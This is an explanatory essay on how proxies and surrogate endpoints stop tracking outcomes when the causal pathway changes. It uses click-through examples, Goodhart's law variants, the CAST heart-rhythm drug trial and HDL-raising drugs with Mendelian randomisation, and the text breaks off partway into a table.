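# Reward proxies that fail when the mechanism linking them to outcomes changes

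## Proxies, outcomes and the ways their connection can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people or machines try to improve in place of the outcome they want. Doctors lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. Website operators count clicks because they cannot observe satisfaction directly, and AI developers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests because checking whether software really works takes far longer. The usual term in medicine is surrogate endpoint, which *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) defines as a measure used in place of the true outcome.

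The main attraction of a proxy is that it saves time. In one form of early breast cancer, it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen for a fifth to die (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore produce results in roughly half the time.

A proxy is useful only while some chain of causes, the pathway, keeps it correlated with the outcome. It can fail because the mix of cases changes while the pathway works as before within each kind of case, or because the pathway itself changes. Arithmetic on existing data can correct for a new mix of cases, but a changed pathway usually requires new measurements of the outcome.

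### Causes, interventions and mediation

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly causes the second. Suppose that interest in a subject causes a visitor both to click on an article and to be satisfied afterwards. The diagram has one arrow from interest to clicking and another from interest to satisfaction. Clicking and satisfaction are correlated because they share this cause, even though no arrow runs from clicking to satisfaction.

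An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this is surgery on the diagram: erase every arrow that points into the variable, fix the variable's value, and leave everything else as it was. The notation is do(S = 1) for setting S to 1, as opposed to merely observing that S equals 1. A small example in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) brings out how far apart the two can be. Put into the terms of the website, a share p of visitors is interested, and interest alone decides both whether a visitor clicks (S = 1) and whether the visitor is satisfied (Y = 1). Then

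P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) = p.

Every click the site observes comes from a satisfied visitor, so the old data would have shown clicks to be a perfect proxy for satisfaction. But if p is 30% and the site starts opening the article automatically for everybody, it still satisfies only 30% of visitors.

Breast cancer treatment provides a real example of this gap. When patients receive drugs before surgery, pathologists check whether any invasive cancer remains in the removed tissue. Buyse and colleagues report pooled data from 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with no remaining cancer had less than half the rate of later relapse or other adverse events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). The measure therefore predicts an individual patient's outcome well. But across the trials, a drug's effect on the measure accounted for only about 3% of the variation in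 its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25). Twelve trials of quite different treatments can't give a precise estimate, though even the top of that interval is low. One likely reason is again the shared cause, since patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the drug does.

What would make a proxy safe to act on? The strongest condition is full mediation, which means that the whole effect of an intervention on the outcome passes through the proxy, with no side path around it. Buyse and colleagues express mediation as a proportion, from 100% for a perfect surrogate to 0% for a treatment that affects the proxy and survival quite separately. The statistician Ross Prentice turned the idea into a test in 1989. His key criterion, as *Informed decision‐making* sets it out, is

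λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome strikes at time t, S is the patient's proxy history up to then and Z is the treatment group. In words: for anyone who already knows the proxy, learning which treatment the patient received adds nothing about the patient's risk.

The criterion is hard to use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting standard for clinical trials, rates Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice, and Buyse and colleagues point out that estimating the mediated share requires assumptions that no data can test. Hoefen and colleagues found a further difficulty in a trial of solanezumab, an antibody against the amyloid protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. They estimated how much of the drug's effect on cognitive decline passed through amyloid.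 The estimate was close to zero, as expected for a drug that had shown no benefit, but the width of the confidence interval varied by up to a factor of 17 across reasonable choices of measures and adjustments.

Whether a proxy mediates the effect on an outcome also depends on the intervention. A new drug can change the same blood marker as an old one but have other effects too. If those effects are harmful enough, the result is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy, a better proxy improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

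### Input shift and pathway change

Let S be the proxy, Y the outcome, and X the inputs recorded for each case, such as the type of user, the patient's age or the kind of task. The quantity to watch is P(Y | S, X), the probability of the outcome given the proxy value and the recorded inputs.

In an input shift, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | S, X) does not. In a pathway change, P(Y | S, X) changes, so the same inputs and proxy value go with a different outcome. The nearest machine-learning term is concept shift, but the vocabulary is unsettled. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists seven alternative names for one kind of shift.

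A pathway change is either a new route or an altered mechanism. With a new route, the causal rules stay the same, but something now raises the proxy while doing little for the outcome or harming it. With an altered mechanism, one of the causal rules has changed, for instance because users have learned something or doctors treat patients differently.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. On a news site, 74% of clicks lead to satisfaction. Keen users make 80% of the clicks and are satisfied after 80% of them; casual users make the other 20% and are satisfied after half. That gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The same clicks also divide by what prompted them. Interest in the subject prompts 90%, and these satisfy 80% of the time. Teaser headlines, which hold back the point of the story, prompt 10%, and these satisfy 20% of the time. Again the total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. (The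 two divisions agree if keen users click only from interest and casual users click on teasers half the time.)

Now let one thing go wrong at a time.

(a) In an input shift, the site attracts a broader public, and keen clicks fall from 80% to 30% of the total, with casual clicks making up the rest. The satisfaction rates stay at 80% for keen clicks and 50% for casual ones, so overall satisfaction falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%.

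In case (b), clicks come by a new route. The audience stays the same, but editors find that teasers draw clicks, and the share of clicks prompted by teasers rather than interest rises from 10% to 60%. With satisfaction at 80% for interest clicks and 20% for teaser clicks, overall satisfaction falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. If teasers now prompt half of keen users' clicks and all of casual users', satisfaction drops to 50% among keen users' clicks and 20% among casual users'.

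(c) The mechanism changes. The audience and headlines stay the same, but readers have tired of the site's format, and those who click out of interest are now satisfied only 60% of the time. The overall satisfaction rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56%.

An analyst who knows only the user types can try to forecast the new satisfaction rate by reweighting, which means keeping the old rate for each type and averaging with the new shares:

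forecast = Σ (old satisfaction rate for type x) × (new share of clicks from type x).

| | Keen clicks that satisfy | Casual clicks that satisfy | All clicks that satisfy | Forecast by user type | Forecast by what prompted the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 50% | 74% | – | – |
| (a) Input shift | 80% | 50% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| (b) New route | 50% | 20% | 44% | 74% | 44% |
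| (c) Altered mechanism | 60% | 40% | 56% | 74% | 74% |

Reweighting by user type predicts the overall rate exactly in (a) but fails completely in (b) and (c), where the user shares have not changed and the forecast therefore stays at 74%. The analyst could not tell from the overall rate alone which kind of failure had happened, since 59% and 56% are so close. The rates within each user type would distinguish them, but click counts don't provide those rates, so someone has to ask a sample of keen and casual users whether they were satisfied.

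The number of satisfying clicks can rise even as their share of all clicks falls, so whether a new route to clicks is wasteful or harmful depends on what it displaces. Suppose the site starts with 100 clicks, of which 90 come from interest and 74 are satisfying. If the teasers add clicks without displacing those 90, a 40/60 split between interest and teaser clicks means 225 clicks, 99 of them satisfying. The site wastes more of its readers' time but satisfies more visits than before. If the teasers instead push better articles off the page, leaving 60 interest clicks and 90 teaser clicks, total clicks rise to 150 but satisfying ones fall to 66.

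A change in mechanism can make even a fully mediating proxy fail. Trials in advanced colorectal cancer often measure the time until the tumour grows again or the patient dies. Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of 10 trials with 1,744 patients, from a period when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatment left after the tumour had grown. In those trials, treatment effects on this proxy accounted for nearly all the variation in effects on survival (R² = 0.98, interval 0.88 to 1.00). In a more recent analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, R² was 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). Buyse and colleagues attribute the drop to other active drugs that had become available for use once the tumour grew, which made survival depend more on what happened afterwards. The two sets of trials also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that later treatment caused the whole drop. Even so, when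 doctors respond to the proxy by changing treatment, the link from proxy to survival is no longer the one that the earlier trials measured.

### The same failure can fall on either side

As the last column of the table shows, an analyst who had recorded what prompted each click would have correctly forecast 44% in case (b), because the satisfaction rates for interest clicks and teaser clicks stayed the same and only their shares changed. The same event is therefore a pathway change for an analyst who records user types and an input shift for one who records headlines.

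Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, consider a hidden variable U that influences both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of U changes, covariate shift and concept shift can appear at once in the recorded data, even though the relation between inputs and outcome at each fixed value of U stays the same. In their simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data learned that it fell. González and colleagues describe a milder version in marine ecology, where researchers count plankton in broad classes. A bloom of one species changes what a typical member of its class looks like. If the researchers had labelled the species separately, they would have seen only a change in the species' proportions.

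Even an imperfect record of U helps, as Reddy and colleagues found when they gave their model a variable that was merely informative about U. In the click example, if a filter detects four in five teasers and never flags an honest headline, reweighting on its flags gives a forecast of about 51% satisfaction in case (b). The true figure is 44%, and the forecast without the filter was 74%, so a fairly crude filter removes most of the error.

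Taken to its conclusion, the argument could eliminate the distinction. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post that writes up a colleague's ideas, Mateusz argues that acting on a variable can never, strictly speaking, change a correct causal diagram. It only seems to when the diagram omits variables that the arrows depend on. On this view, even case (c) is an input shift for anyone who recorded how tired each reader was of the format.

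That is right in principle, but in practice reweighting requires that the relevant variable was recorded and that it took its new value in some past cases. Nobody has a complete record, so the variable may be missing. The new value may also have never occurred before. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the change in an outcome's probability has no definite value for inputs that appear in only one of the two settings being compared. If the site had never run a teaser before, the analyst would have had no 20% satisfaction rate to multiply by the new 60% share.

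Any classification therefore has to state which inputs X includes, and the fair choice is the inputs people were recording when they relied on the proxy. If X included variables identified only after the failure, most pathway changes would count as input shifts and look much easier to repair than they were.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The best-known account of failing proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a policymaker uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four variants, extending Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. It classifies failures by how optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal. This is close to classifying them by what happened to the pathway between proxy and outcome,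 but the categories have different boundaries.

Regressional Goodhart does not require anything to change. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the cases with the highest proxy also favours those with large positive errors. Where goal and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a case that scores two units above average on the proxy will on average be one unit above average on the goal. P(Y | S, X) stays the same, and the buyer has simply expected too much from a high score. Garrabrant's post rates this as by far the most benign variant, which is true for well-behaved errors because a higher proxy still means a better goal on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reserves the word "strong" for cases in which the goal gets worse as the proxy rises. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result depends largely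 on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail, meaning that it produces extreme values more readily. Optimisation stays useful when the goal's tail is heavier, but as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Optimising a proxy can therefore do harm even when no mechanism has changed, and neither input shift nor pathway change covers this case.

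Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relation does not hold. Sometimes the relation was only an approximation that worked in the observed range. Sometimes a different rule applies beyond a boundary. For example, wind speed rises with height differently below and above the top of the atmosphere's boundary layer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second kind a "change in regime", though the mechanism usually has not changed. In the wind example, both rules held all along, and only the altitude changed. This kind of failure is closer to an input shift into a range with no data, where there are no observations to reweight.

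Causal Goodhart, in which an intervention breaks the relation between proxy and outcome, is the closest to pathway change. Garrabrant's post offers a test for it, which is whether the problem goes away when one only selects cases with a high proxy and does nothing to raise it. For example, people who are good at basketball tend to be tall, but taking up basketball does not make anyone taller. In the simplest subtype, metric manipulation, somebody sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. This adds a new way to change the proxy without improving the outcome. Another example looks more like an altered mechanism. A developer uses a model of wind speeds to pick a site, then builds so many windmills there that the wind slows down.

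Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a probably legendary episode in colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when the regulator chose the metric, and increases it. This closely matches the description of a new route, and it fits the teaser headlines exactly. However, a case is adversarial because of who acted, whereas a new route is defined by how the proxy rose. An editor who writes teasers for a bonus is an adversarial case, while a ranking program that promotes teasers because they draw clicks, with no rival purpose behind it, is arguably a causal one, even though the satisfaction rate is 44% in both.

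The typology in Mateusz's post is closer to the three kinds of change in the click example. It sorts mistakes by whether the agent's model had the wrong arrows, the wrong functions along the arrows, or the wrong distribution for the background variables. These correspond roughly to a new route, an altered mechanism and an input shift. The typology also separates models that were wrong from the start, those that went out of date, and those that failed because of the agent's own action. This second distinction is worth keeping. Readers may tire of a format whatever the site does, or because the site has spent a year optimising for clicks. Not optimising for clicks would have prevented the failure only in the latter case.

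### Four questions for any case

Actual failures seldom arrive with labels, and their causes often overlap. Four questions help to sort them.

1. What was the assumed pathway? On the news site, people took a click to be a sign of interest, and interest to lead to satisfaction. Often nobody wrote the assumption down, and it has to be inferred from how they used the proxy.
2. What changed: the mix of cases, the causes that raise the proxy, or a causal rule? Sometimes nothing did, and the proxy was weaker from the start than its users believed.
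3. Would reweighting the inputs have repaired it? The inputs are those on record at the time. For the teaser headlines the answer is no with user types and yes with headline types.
4. Could it have been foreseen? A general warning that proxies fail does not count. The forecast has to name the route or the mechanism, from evidence available beforehand. On the news site that evidence existed, since a tenth of the clicks already came from teasers and four in five of those left the reader dissatisfied.

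## Heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats and raised deaths

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and interrupt the normal rhythm. Patients often don't notice them. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die, and Maloney (1989) recounts in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier American studies had found this link regardless of how well the heart pumped. Many sudden deaths come from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood. Extra beats seemed a likely trigger, and if they were, a drug that removed them would save lives.

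Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular beats very effectively. By the spring of 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to the manufacturers, though some took them for other rhythm disorders. Nobody had tested whether the drugs prolonged life. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing irregular beats, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an account by the trial's sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The institute first ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which compared four drugs with placebo but was too small to measure any effect on deaths, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

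### The trial

The full trial, CAST, began enrolling in 1987. It took patients who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder and few or no symptoms from them. Before randomisation, every patient tried the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that cut the extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Only patients who reached both targets and tolerated the drug were randomly assigned to the active drug or a matching placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the open stage and 1,727 (75%) had been randomised (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

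The trial therefore compared only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by a drug. In April 1989 the safety board found an excess of deaths among patients taking encainide and flecainide, and the sponsor stopped that part of the trial. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients assigned to the two drugs, 432 received encainide and 323 received flecainide.

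| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of those on placebo, an excess of 4.8 deaths per 100. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0004 for the deaths from arrhythmia alone). New heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, against 3 on placebo. Echt and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the excess to scarred heart muscle and muscle still short of blood.

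A third drug, moricizine, had shown no clear excess of deaths, so the researchers continued with it alone in CAST-II. This time they also used a control group in the first two weeks, when patients were trying out the drug. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 without it, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Among patients in the long-term phase, arrhythmias caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). In the first trial, the researchers randomised patients only after the try-out stage, so any patient whom encainide or flecainide killed in the first days is missing from the table.

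The number of deaths outside the trial is much less certain. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) repeats a 1997 estimate that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. At the trial's rate of 4.8 excess deaths per 100 patients over ten months, that many deaths would require about a million patients as vulnerable as those in CAST.

### What randomisation rules out

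Across CAST and CAST-II, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and 34% fewer after adjustment for other differences. A doctor who followed only their own patients would have seen those with the best suppression live longest, and might well have concluded that the drug was preventing deaths rather than causing them.

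Random assignment removes such differences between the groups, apart from chance. Let Y be death, S the degree of suppression, Z the treatment group and X everything about a patient before the draw, whether or not anyone recorded it. The death rate in a group is then

P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S, X, Z) × P(S | X, Z) × P(X),

where the sum runs over all values of S and X. The last term does not depend on Z, because the draw gives both groups the same mix of patients. Suppose that P(Y | S, X, Z) did not depend on Z either, and that for every kind of patient more suppression meant fewer deaths. The drug group, with more suppression, would then have had fewer deaths. It had more than twice as many, so at least one of those two assumptions was false. Either a given degree of suppression meant something different for survival when a drug had produced it, or suppression did not protect every kind of patient.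 Both are faults in the pathway, and no difference in the mix of patients can explain the result.

That argument covers only the patients in the trial. It does not address transportability, which is whether a causal relation learned in one setting holds in another, such as a different group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for patients like those in CAST but argues that doctors have extended it to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

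### Prentice's criterion

In April 1989, the month the safety board met, Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. The usual definition required little more than a good correlation and a biological rationale. Under Prentice's definition, a proxy is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on the proxy is also a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome.

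His main criterion, λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), works because of an averaging argument. A treatment group's death rate is the average of the rates that go with each proxy history, weighted by how common each history is in that group:

λ(t | Z) = E[λ(t | S, Z) | Z].

Under the criterion, the term inside the brackets becomes λ(t | S), so the treatment can affect the death rate only by changing how common each proxy history is. A drug that doesn't change the proxy therefore can't change the outcome. To infer a change in the outcome from a change in the proxy, Prentice also requires that the proxy predict the outcome and that the drug's effects on different proxy histories not cancel out.

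On this definition, a proxy is valid only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one when comparing cholesterol drugs. A proxy does not meet the definition if treatments affect deaths through "pathways that bypass" it.

Ordinary correlation cannot reveal such a bypass, because it is measured in patients who have not had the new treatment. CAST's patients had many extra beats and the drugs suppressed them, but neither fact showed what else the drugs did to the heart.

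### The surrogate paradox and its three sources

CAST has become a standard example of the surrogate paradox. Strictly, it fits only a looser version, in which a better proxy is associated with a better outcome but may not cause it, because no trial had shown that suppressing extra beats saves lives. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions by VanderWeele, one for each source of the paradox: whether the treatment might worsen the outcome directly, whether something else might explain the link between proxy and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the proxy in different people from those in whom the proxy affects the outcome.

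**A direct effect.** Suppose that a drug raises suppression by 0.8 units, that each unit averts 2 deaths per 100 patients, and that the drug also causes 5 deaths per 100 by a path that has nothing to do with suppression. The extra deaths per 100 are

5 − (0.8 × 2) = 5 − 1.6 = 3.4.

A more powerful drug would barely help. Raising suppression by a full unit instead of 0.8 would avert 2 deaths per 100 rather than 1.6, still leaving a net 3 extra deaths. The original drug saves lives overall only if it directly causes fewer than 1.6 deaths per 100, and measurements of suppression are the same whether it causes 0 or 5.

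The actual trial measured only the net figure, 4.8 per 100, so its data on deaths cannot separate the drugs' direct harm from any benefit of suppression. The direct harm was 4.8 if suppression did nothing for survival, or 6.4 if suppression averted 1.6 deaths per 100.

*Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes an older case of the same kind. In trials between 1960 and 1975, high doses of the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol shrank prostate tumours and delayed the disease, but patients on a low dose or placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. Conversely, interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disease from serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that researchers had expected it to work through.

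Extra beats could predict death without causing it if both result from a hidden common cause, such as a badly damaged heart. A drug that suppressed the beats would then be useless but not deadly, so this explanation cannot account for the excess deaths in CAST unless the drugs also did some other harm.

A common cause also complicates Prentice's criterion, which does not account for one, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. If two patients have equally few extra beats, the one on placebo probably has a fairly sound heart, while the one on the drug may have a damaged heart whose extra beats the drug has suppressed. Their risks of death could differ even if the drug had no direct effect on survival.

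Even if a drug affects deaths only through suppression (full mediation) and suppression benefits every patient, the drug can raise average suppression and still raise deaths if it lowers suppression in the patients who need it most. In another invented example, a drug raises suppression by one unit in 90 of 100 patients and lowers it by one unit in the other 10. Each unit of suppression averts 1 death per 100 patients among the 90, but 30 per 100 among the 10, whose hearts are fragile.

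On average the drug raises suppression by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units, and a unit of suppression averts (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 deaths per 100 patients. Multiplying the two averages gives a forecast of about 3.1 deaths averted. The drug actually averts 0.9 deaths among the 90 patients and causes 3 among the 10, a net increase of 2.1 deaths. The forecast has the wrong sign because the drug reduces suppression in the 10 patients whose survival depends on it most.

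This version is unlikely in CAST because the researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats had fallen sharply during screening. A direct effect remains the most natural explanation, though the trial did not prove it.

A treatment that helps on average can still harm some patients. Ma and colleagues construct a case that satisfies Prentice's criterion exactly, in which the treatment never worsens anyone's proxy and a better proxy never harms anyone. The treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5% of people do worse with it than they would without it.

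### The four questions

Doctors assumed that extra beats could lead to a fatal arrhythmia. The trial changed how patients came to have few extra beats. In the earlier studies, patients with low counts had them without these drugs, and their hearts were often healthier. In the trial, a drug lowered the count and also affected the rest of the heart. The underlying cause-and-effect relationships did not have to change, since encainide and flecainide would presumably have affected such patients the same way five years earlier.

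Extra beats may also have been a weaker proxy for the risk of death than doctors believed. Among CAST's placebo patients, deaths did not rise with the frequency of extra beats, although they did among treated patients. This evidence is weak, because few placebo patients died and everyone entered the trial with frequent extra beats.

Reweighting patients by the recorded variables would not have fixed the failure, because age, pumping strength and time since the heart attack had the same distribution in both groups. Adding encainide use as another input would have worked in principle, but before the trial nobody had a reliable death rate for patients taking the drug.

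A forecaster in 1987 could have identified how the proxy might fail. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had linked flecainide to new or worse arrhythmias, especially in patients with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Maloney reports that the drugs' official labelling included the risk of worsening the rhythm in some patients, while advertisements in medical journals played it down.

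It was harder to predict that the drugs would do more harm than good, and the result surprised the safety board. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, thought it especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death. A moderate risk also limits how much good a drug can do. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports one-year mortality of 3.9% on placebo. Arrhythmia caused 16 of the 26 placebo deaths, so even a drug that prevented every such death would have saved only about 2.4 patients per 100 in a year. If the drug itself killed more patients than that, it would have raised total deaths. Earlier studies had found higher mortality, so the possible benefit would have looked larger before the trial.

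Closer monitoring of individual patients would probably not have revealed the danger. While patients were trying out the drugs, new non-fatal attacks of sustained rapid rhythm were no more common on the drugs (0.4%) than on placebo (0.5%), and extra beats increased about equally often in both groups. But deaths from arrhythmia were three times as common on the drugs (1.6% against 0.5%).

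## HDL, LDL and lipoprotein(a): three blood markers and what genetics predicted

Cholesterol travels in the blood inside small particles of fat and protein. Standard blood tests separately measure the cholesterol in low-density particles (LDL) and high-density particles (HDL). A third kind of particle, lipoprotein(a) or Lp(a), resembles LDL with an extra protein attached, and a person's level of it depends mostly on one gene. People with high LDL or high Lp(a) have more heart attacks, and people with high HDL have fewer. Drug companies have tried to prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL and Lp(a) and by raising HDL.

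The doctors who prescribed encainide had little evidence beyond a correlation and a plausible biological explanation. For blood lipids, there was also genetic evidence. Some people inherit unusually high or low levels of a marker, and researchers can check whether those people have more or less heart disease. Geneticists have estimated the effect of changing HDL, LDL and lipoprotein(a), and drug trials have changed all three.

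### How Mendelian randomisation works

A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and chance decides which. If a variant of the gene raises a marker, inheriting it is rather like being assigned to the treatment group of a trial at conception. Mendelian randomisation uses this lottery in four steps:

1. Find a variant that shifts the marker.
2. Group people by whether they carry the variant, ignoring their actual marker levels.
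3. Compare how often the disease occurs in the two groups.
4. Divide the difference in disease by the difference in the marker.

Let S be the marker, Y the disease, and G equal 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. With E for the average,

effect of one unit of S on Y = [E(Y | G = 1) − E(Y | G = 0)] / [E(S | G = 1) − E(S | G = 0)].

Suppose that being fit raises a marker by 20 units and cuts the risk of a heart attack from 15% to 5%, while the marker itself has no effect on that risk. Half of the population is fit. A genetic variant adds 10 units to the marker, and half of each group, fit and unfit, carries it.

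| | Marker level | Risk of heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit, no variant | 40 | 15% |
| Unfit, variant | 50 | 15% |
| Fit, no variant | 60 | 5% |
| Fit, variant | 70 | 5% |

The two rows with high markers have an average risk of 5%, and the two with low markers have 15%. Their markers differ by 20 units on average, so each unit seems to avert half a percentage point of risk. But carriers of the variant average 60 units and non-carriers 50, and both groups have a risk of 10%. Dividing the difference in risk by the difference in markers gives an estimated effect of 0/10, or zero, which is correct. If each unit really averted 0.2 points, the carriers' risk would be 8%, and the formula would give −2/10 = −0.2.

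The method requires three assumptions. The variant must shift the marker, which is easy to check. The variant must not share a cause with the disease, as it would if it were more common in an ethnic group that had more heart disease for other reasons. And the variant must affect the disease only through the marker. This is full mediation again, with a gene in place of a drug. Researchers usually look for several variants that shift the marker in different ways, since those are unlikely to share a side effect.

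Even when all three hold, the estimate describes the effect of a small difference that lasts from birth, whereas a drug makes a large change late in life for a few years. The drug may also have effects that the gene does not.

### Raising HDL

Observational evidence that HDL protects against heart disease was strong. *Major Lipids, Apolipoproteins, and Risk of Vascular Disease* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2009) pooled 68 studies with about 300,000 people and found 22% less coronary heart disease for every 15 mg/dL of extra HDL, after adjustment for other risk factors. HDL particles also carry cholesterol away from tissues, which suggested a mechanism for the correlation.

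A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including LDL, so blocking it raises HDL. Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, which randomised 15,067 high-risk patients to a statin with or without torcetrapib. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, reported that after a year torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. Both changes were in the desired direction, but patients on torcetrapib had 25% more major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and 93 of them died, compared with 59 in the control group. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

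This looks like the surrogate paradox, but HDL might be useless as a target, or torcetrapib might have done harm that outweighed a real benefit. There was good evidence that the drug did harm by another path. In the torcetrapib group, blood pressure rose by 5.4 mmHg, potassium fell, and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, increased. Forrest and colleagues (2008) found that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in animals that have no CETP, so inhibiting CETP could not have been the cause.

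A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the harm was. Trials of LDL-lowering drugs give a rule of thumb that Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, quotes from Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London: 38 mg/dL less LDL means 22% fewer events. Patients in ILLUMINATE started at about 80 mg/dL, so a 25% cut was worth about 20 mg/dL, or

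1 − 0.78^(20/38) ≈ 12% fewer events.

If lower LDL alone would have reduced events by 12%, the drug's other effects must have multiplied the event rate by 1.25/0.88, or about 1.4, to produce a 25% increase. The true factor was probably somewhat smaller, because the trial stopped after only a year and a half, before LDL reductions usually have their full effect. Either way, ILLUMINATE could not show whether raising HDL was beneficial, because the drug's harm hid any effect of raising HDL.

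Roche's dalcetrapib gave a much cleaner test because it raised HDL by about 30%, hardly changed LDL, and had at most a slight effect on blood pressure. In *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) found no benefit among 15,871 patients (hazard ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16).

### What the genetic studies of HDL found, and when

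Most of the useful genetic evidence arrived after ILLUMINATE. An earlier study, from 1996, linked CETP mutations in Japanese-American men to more heart disease despite higher HDL. In 2008, Frikke-Schmidt and colleagues studied Danes with very low HDL caused by mutations in another gene, ABCA1. Observational data implied that carriers should have about 70% more heart disease, but they showed no excess. Carriers were rare, however, so the estimate was imprecise. The same year, Thompson and colleagues pooled studies of common CETP variants and found that variants that slightly raised HDL were associated with about 5% fewer coronary events. That result was ambiguous because the variants also slightly lowered LDL.

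The most thorough study was *Plasma HDL Cholesterol and Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012). It used a variant in a gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had 5.5 mg/dL more HDL, with no difference in LDL, and if HDL protected people as the correlations implied, they should have had 13% fewer heart attacks. They had 1% fewer (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.88 to 1.11). Voight and colleagues also combined 14 variants that affect HDL into a score and did the same for LDL, which allowed a direct comparison between the two markers:

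| Change in heart attack odds for one standard deviation more of the marker | From ordinary correlation | From inherited variants |
|---|---|---|
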